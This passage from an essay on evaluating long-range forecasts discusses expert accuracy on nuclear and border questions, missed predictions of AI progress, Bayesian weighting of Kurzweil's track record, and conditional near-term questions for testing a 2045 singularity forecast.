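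The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports the results as AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Border changes were harder to forecast, with scores of 0.75 or more at every horizon.

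These scores are remarkably high for forecasts made 25 years ahead, so long-range forecasting can work. But *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that the questions were fairly easy and that the forecasters may have been unusually good. Few countries ever try to build a bomb, and an expert in 1997 could see which ones were trying. AUC also measures only ranking, so doubling every probability would have left the scores unchanged but made the probabilities far less accurate.

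Kurzweil's 2045 forecast differs from the ones Tetlock's experts made. The experts could rank many countries by how close each was to a known event that had happened elsewhere, but there are no earlier singularities to compare with Kurzweil's. The experts were also forecasting whether slow-moving things would change, and the right forecast was usually that they probably wouldn't.

Sceptics about AI should also be judged on their track record, which is currently poor. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it 8.6 percent on average and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. In July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute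 says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

The superforecasters had earned their title on questions about politics and economics that mostly resolved within a year or so, and they still missed here. But these misses were on tests, and a model can do well on a test long before it can do a job. They are a reason to trust the institute's late median dates for human-level AI less, but not to adopt Kurzweil's date instead.

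Sceptics can also collect easy successes. Anyone who has predicted each January since 1956 that human-level AI won't arrive that year has been right every time so far, and will keep being right until it does arrive. That record shows no skill over a baseline forecast of "nothing changes", because the two forecasts are the same. A forecaster's status is no better a guide to accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues compared the researchers who launched AI at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956 with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who criticised the field. The researchers should have been more reliable by any reasonable standard, but their predictions were wildly inaccurate and many of Dreyfus's criticisms proved right.

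### Whether success carries over

Suppose Kurzweil's ten-year predictions about phones and computers had been very accurate. How much that record should raise your confidence in a singularity by 2045 depends on how much more likely such a record would be in a world heading for a singularity than in a world that isn't.

A reader who starts by giving the singularity a 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, multiplies those odds by the chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the belief is false. The numbers below are invented.

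| Assumption | Chance of a good record if a singularity is coming | Chance of a good record if it isn't | Belief after a good record | Belief after a poor record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same process drives both | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| The two have little in common | 33% | 30% | 11% | 10% |

If one law of accelerating returns governs both products and minds, a good record triples the odds that Kurzweil's 2045 forecast is right. If the two are nearly unrelated, the same record raises your confidence in the forecast by about one percentage point. The last column is a problem for Kurzweil's supporters, because anyone who would count a good record strongly in favour of 2045 must also count a poor one against it, and independent judges found most of his predictions for 2019 wrong.

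Armstrong and Sotala draw a distinction that helps in choosing between the assumptions. Some advances need only "grind", meaning a lot of money and hard work, and people are fairly good at predicting those. Phones became wireless through grind, and computing gets cheaper through the grind of thousands of engineers. Other advances need an insight that nobody has yet had. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, even though they know exactly what needs proving. Nanobots that join brains to computers probably need several insights. Experts also judge better when they get quick feedback and face similar problems repeatedly. Kurzweil had both when he designed products around parts that would be available a few years later, but he has neither when he forecasts a singularity.

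The assumption that the two have little in common therefore seems closer to the truth for the 2045 forecast. The forecast of human-level AI by 2029 falls somewhere in between, because it depends more on computing and recent progress has come largely from building bigger systems.

A forecaster's track record also matters less once you have examined the argument yourself. A mechanic's reputation is nearly all you have to go on if you know nothing about engines, but it adds little if you can see the cracked hose. Readers who have checked Kurzweil's data on computing prices and brain measurements should give his record less weight than readers who have only heard his dates.

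### Testing a distant forecast with nearer questions

Forecasters can provide relevant evidence before 2045 by also making predictions about earlier dates. *Forecasting Our World in Data the next 100 years* describes a tournament in which Metaculus asked people to forecast 30 measures of technology, development and social progress. The forecasts covered horizons from one year to a hundred, so the early results give some idea of how much to trust the same people's later forecasts.

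A conditional question ties the near event to the distant one more closely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to the merger of human and machine intelligence by 2045. She also gives a 20 percent chance that surgeons will have put brain implants in a thousand healthy people by 2035. She then states two conditional probabilities:

- If that happens, the chance of the merger by 2045 is 30 percent.
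- If it doesn't, the chance is 5 percent.

These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. She has now committed to halving her forecast if few healthy people have implants by the end of 2035, unless she finds new evidence for keeping it. Kurzweil and his critics could publish similar pairs of numbers. The most useful questions are about near events to which the two sides give very different probabilities, because one side's forecasts will soon turn out much worse than the other's.

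The question also has to help test the forecast of the distant event. A price target for computing would be easy to check, but if both sides expect prices to keep falling, the result won't change either side's mind. They would disagree more about implants, though a question about them could mislead if people bought implants for games and the devices did nothing for their intelligence. Near-term questions also favour whoever best understands the next few years, and that person may not be the best at forecasting the next twenty.

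According to *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post on the early results of a forecasting tournament, a long-range forecast depends on so many conditions that people's answers read more like opinion polls. Prize money does little to fix this, because at 5 percent interest a $100 prize due in nineteen years is worth only about $40 today, and some of the forecasters won't live to collect it.

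The conditional probabilities can't be tested until 2045, and then only one of them can be. If fewer than a thousand healthy people have implants by 2035, nobody will ever learn whether 30 percent was the right probability for the case in which at least a thousand do.
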